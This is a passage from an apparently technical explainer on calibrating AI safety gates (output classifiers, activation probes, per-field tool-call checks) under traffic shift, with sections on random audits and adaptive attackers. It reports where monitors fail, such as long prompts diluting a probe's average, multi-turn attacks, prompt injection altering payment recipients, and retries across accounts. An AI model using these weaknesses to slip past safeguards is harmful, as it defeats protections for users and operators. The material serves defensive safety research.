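For a gate, the method works only if the harmful calibration examples came from the old traffic. If testers wrote them, the designer has to compare them with new harmful outputs, which can be found only by labeling. The calibration set must also include every kind of new harmful output, because weighting can't account for a kind that has no examples. Even under these conditions, the classifier may give harmful outputs the wrong weights if they are as rare as one in 10,000, because it learns almost entirely from acceptable ones.

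### When the definition of harm changes

A company may rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did for biology, or chemists may discover that a common compound is a precursor to a poison. The same text then needs a different label, and no amount of unlabelled traffic can reveal this. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) proved a related result for forecasts whose outcomes only sometimes become known. Without further assumptions, the data cannot determine how often the forecasts fail when the outcome stays unknown.

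Only new labels help, but they don't always require new outputs. After a policy change, the company can relabel its old calibration outputs under the new rules. It needs to have kept the acceptable outputs as well as the harmful ones, because any newly harmful output was labeled acceptable before.

### A bound for any change

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. "The gate releases this output" is one such event, so for a fixed gate

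new leak rate ≤ old leak rate + distance between old and new harmful outputs

In the language example, the share of harmful outputs in other languages rises from 10% to 50%. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.4. The bound is therefore 41.9%, although the leak rate is only 5.5%.

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applies this bound to a gate on orders for synthetic DNA. The gate combined a search for similar known toxins, hazard ratings from five language models, and a comparison of the order's description with those of known toxins. Hasan left out one biological family at a time, such as cone snails or wolf spiders, calibrated the gate to miss at most 5% of toxins on average, and tested it on the missing family. The estimated distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, so the bound on the miss rate ranged from 24% to 49%. The gate missed no toxins in any of the ten families.

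The perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because each family had only 5 to 29 test toxins. A gate that missed 45% of toxins would still have a 5% chance of catching all five in the smallest family. The distances are uncertain too. Hasan estimated them from histograms of the gate's scores, and says this is a coarse approximation and not an upper bound. The estimated distances also tended to be larger for families with fewer test cases, so some of the measured distance may be sampling noise. The ceilings of 24% to 49% are therefore not strict guarantees.

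Unlabelled traffic is little help in estimating the distance between old and new harmful outputs. If the chemistry assistant's harmful outputs all changed completely and its acceptable outputs stayed the same, the distance between old and new traffic as a whole would be at most 0.0001.

### Probes that fail on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured how a large shift affects real gates, though theirs screened prompts rather than outputs. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request appeared alongside a large amount of computer code.

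| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Probe chosen for further experiments | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
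| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages over the whole prompt. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens makes up about 0.1% of a prompt of 900,000 tokens, so it barely affects the average. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but this wasn't enough. Using only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack, but a long prompt contains so many tokens that harmless ones often triggered the probe. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

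Reweighting could not have fixed the linear probe's threshold, because a calibration set of short prompts contains no long prompts to upweight. The total variation bound would not have helped either. Short and long prompts hardly overlap, so the total variation distance between them is close to 1 and the bound allows any leak rate. Yet the same shift that made the linear probe almost useless reduced the chosen probe's misses. The effect of a shift depends on the gate as well as the size of the shift, so a designer needs labelled examples of the new kind of traffic.

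A gate that works under one shift in traffic may fail under another. The chosen probe missed 2.41% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while the linear probe missed 70.48%. But the chosen probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

### Separate thresholds for different roles

An AI agent acts through tool calls, such as a request to send an email or make a payment. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient. Rahman and colleagues' gate therefore checks each field of a tool call separately. It uses conformal risk control to set a different threshold for each field's *role*, such as "target" for recipients and payment accounts. A *violation* occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the gate allows the change.

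About 12% of the fields in the data were targets, so a 1% cap on violations across all fields would allow violations in about 8% of targets.

To test the gate under shift, one study froze its thresholds and applied it to eight new combinations of models and attacks, with a 2% cap on target violations. A single conformal threshold for all roles met the cap in 57.5% of tests. Separate thresholds for each role met it in every test, whether they were set by conformal risk control or were simple fixed values. Separating the roles therefore mattered more than the calibration method.

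Strictness probably also helped, because a gate that blocks more can tolerate a larger shift before it exceeds its cap. The gate with separate conformal thresholds blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. A gate modelled on an earlier system, PACT, blocked or changed only 6.6% and met the cap in 61% of tests.

Rahman and colleagues also suggest a rule for when to recalibrate. The designer estimates the total variation distance between the old and new scores, and collects new labels when that distance nears the value at which the frozen thresholds would exceed the cap. In a test that gradually added noise to the detector, fixed thresholds for each role exceeded the 2% cap at a distance of about 0.41.

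This figure is a weak basis for a rule. The correlation between distance and violations was only 0.10 for those thresholds, and their average violation rate at each noise level never exceeded 1%. A designer relying on the total variation bound would have to act much sooner. If the current violation rate is 0.5% and the cap is 2%, the bound no longer guarantees compliance once the distance passes 0.015. A designer could use the distance as a warning that a sample should be labeled, but a small distance is not evidence that the gate is still safe.

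Recalibration restores the guarantee but not the detector's accuracy. One new type of attack removed the clue that the detector relied on most. A frozen threshold then allowed violations in 4.8% of target fields on average, and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the threshold for each role reduced this to 0.04%, but the gate blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

### Updating the threshold as labels arrive

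Instead of waiting for a warning, a gate can adjust its threshold after every label. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple way to do this for prediction ranges, which also works for leaks. Let α be the target leak rate and a the *working target*, the rate at which the gate currently calibrates its threshold. After each harmful output, the gate updates a to

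a + γ(α − m)

where m is 1 if the output leaked and 0 if the gate caught it, and γ is the step size. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, a leak lowers the working target by 0.00495 and a catch raises it by 0.00005. One leak therefore cancels out 99 catches, which keeps the long-run leak rate near 1%.

If a falls below zero, the gate blocks everything, so it cannot leak and a has to rise again. If a rises above one, the gate releases everything, and the next harmful output lowers it. Because a stays within these limits, the steps up and down must nearly balance. After T harmful outputs, starting from a working target of a₁, the observed leak rate differs from α by at most

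[max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ] / (γT)

This guarantee holds for any sequence of outputs, however traffic changes. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed method failed badly on the stock of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive method stayed close to its target.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful for rare harms. Starting at a = 1%, the bound is 199/T, so guaranteeing a leak rate of at most 2% takes about 19,900 harmful outputs. The chemistry assistant produces 100 a day, so it would need about 200 days. A step size ten times larger would cut this to about three weeks, but a single leak at the start would push the working target below zero, and the gate would block everything until it had caught about 80 more harmful outputs.

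*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker because it applies only on average over the stream. A gate could meet a 1% target by blocking everything 99% of the time and releasing everything the rest of the time. A long run of easy catches also loosens the threshold, so leaks can cluster when a new kind of attack arrives.

A more basic difficulty is that the gate needs feedback on every harmful output, including those it released. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for adversarial streams typically assume that the true label becomes known at every step. Normally nobody checks what an output gate releases, so the problem of selective feedback arises again.

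### Random audits of released outputs

A designer can get the missing labels by sending a random sample of released outputs to a reviewer. The gate records each output's chance of selection, and each leak the reviewer finds counts as one divided by that chance. For example, a leak with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20. On average, these weighted counts add up to the true number of leaks.

Suppose that 8 of the chemistry assistant's 10 daily leaks are among the 10,000 released outputs with the highest scores. Auditing 5% of those and 0.25% of the other 989,000 takes about 3,000 reviews a day. The resulting estimate of daily leaks is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 31. Spreading the same number of reviews evenly would increase that to about 58. Even with the better design, the company has to average over about 100 days to reduce the standard deviation to 3.

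The audits would find a real leak only once every two or three days. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of acceptable outputs as harmful, they would also report about 60 false leaks a day. A second reviewer therefore needs to check every reported leak before it affects the estimate.

The same weights work in online updates. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a method that makes each adjustment larger when the chance of seeing the label is smaller. With a 0.25% audit rate, one leak would count 400 times as much as with full labelling, so the gate needs a much smaller step size.

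*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that observe an outcome only for the action they choose. In one test, some actions had as little as a 0.1% chance of selection. For the worst-served action, the 90% prediction ranges from a standard online method without weights would have contained the true outcome only about 42% of the time. The method can still look accurate on its record, because most recorded outcomes come from actions the system chose often. Weighting corrects this bias, but its error bound depends on the number of cases multiplied by the lowest selection chance. Lowering that chance from 100% to 1% therefore requires about 100 times as many cases for the same precision.

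*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems that never learn whether their own decisions were right. For each case, the system either predicts a set of possible labels or, at random, requests the label. The method uses only the requested labels to decide how large the sets should be. In a test on safety prompts, it requested about 5% of the labels. At the same level of reliability, its sets were somewhat larger than those from Gibbs and Candès' method, which received every label.

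The guarantee is too loose for rare leaks. With 32 possible thresholds and a million cases, the method requests labels for 1% of them, and its expected success rate may fall up to 4.7 percentage points short of the target. Reducing this margin to 0.1 points would take about 100 billion cases.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" in a different sense. Its *audit model* is a second classifier, trained on part of a small labelled sample of new traffic, that predicts where the old classifier will be wrong. If the old classifier labels an output acceptable and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that the label is right, the new harm probability is 30%. The method then calibrates a threshold on the rest of the sample.

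Random audits measure how often a gate leaks, and they can also supply the labelled sample that an audit model needs to improve the gate's score. But 3,000 audited outputs might include no leaks, leaving the audit model with no examples of leaks to learn from. The designer would have to add harmful examples from other sources, and the guarantee would no longer describe ordinary traffic alone. The audit model also needs new labels each time the traffic changes.

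### Users who adapt

Attackers choose their next request after seeing what the gate did with the last one. The outputs they elicit are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so a certified leak rate doesn't limit their chance of success. Skalse and colleagues' guarantee also excludes attackers, because it assumes the sequence of cases does not depend on the system's decisions. Gibbs and Candès' bound covers them, but only for the long-run average and only with complete labels.

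An attacker who learns nothing from refusals can still succeed by trying many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 does is about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a request that a fixed gate always blocks achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 63%. If a single leak is enough to cause the harm, the designer needs to know the chance that an attacker succeeds before someone stops them.

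Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they point to measures aimed at users as a complement. One such measure is to suspend an account after three blocked outputs. In the example, an attacker then has about a 3% chance of getting one of the first three attempts through. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 26%, so the limit works much better if new accounts are hard to get.

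Suspending accounts after three blocks also affects honest users. With a false-block rate of 0.1%, a user who receives 1,000 outputs has about an 8% chance of at least three false blocks. If the limit counts only the last 100 outputs, the chance of reaching it in any given 100 is about one in 6,500. But a specialist whose acceptable answers the gate blocks 26% of the time would reach the limit after about a dozen questions. It would be better for a person to review the account before suspending it.

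Another response is to use fixed rules. If a rule never lets untrusted text set a payment account, and the software enforces it correctly, a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Rahman and colleagues show that their thresholds approach such a rule as the permitted violation rate goes to zero, though even then the gate blocks only what its detector flags. One strict gate, modelled on CaMeL, a system that isolates high-risk tool calls, cut successful attacks from 39.7% to 1.0% but also interfered with 44.8% of harmless fields.

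Designers also need fresh attacks from *red teams*, testers a company asks to defeat its safeguards. Rahman and colleagues simulated an attacker who picks, from several candidates, the successful attack that is hardest to detect. The gate modelled on PACT allowed violations in 3.6% to 6.5% of target fields, above its 2% cap, while the gate with separate thresholds allowed none. But this attacker chose from recorded attacks and could not respond to the gate's decisions.

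A test of adaptive attackers should let each tester make repeated attempts under the real account limits, and count each tester's whole campaign as one success or failure. To certify with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar campaigns succeed, a company would need 299 independent campaigns without a success. If it can run only 30 and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 10%.
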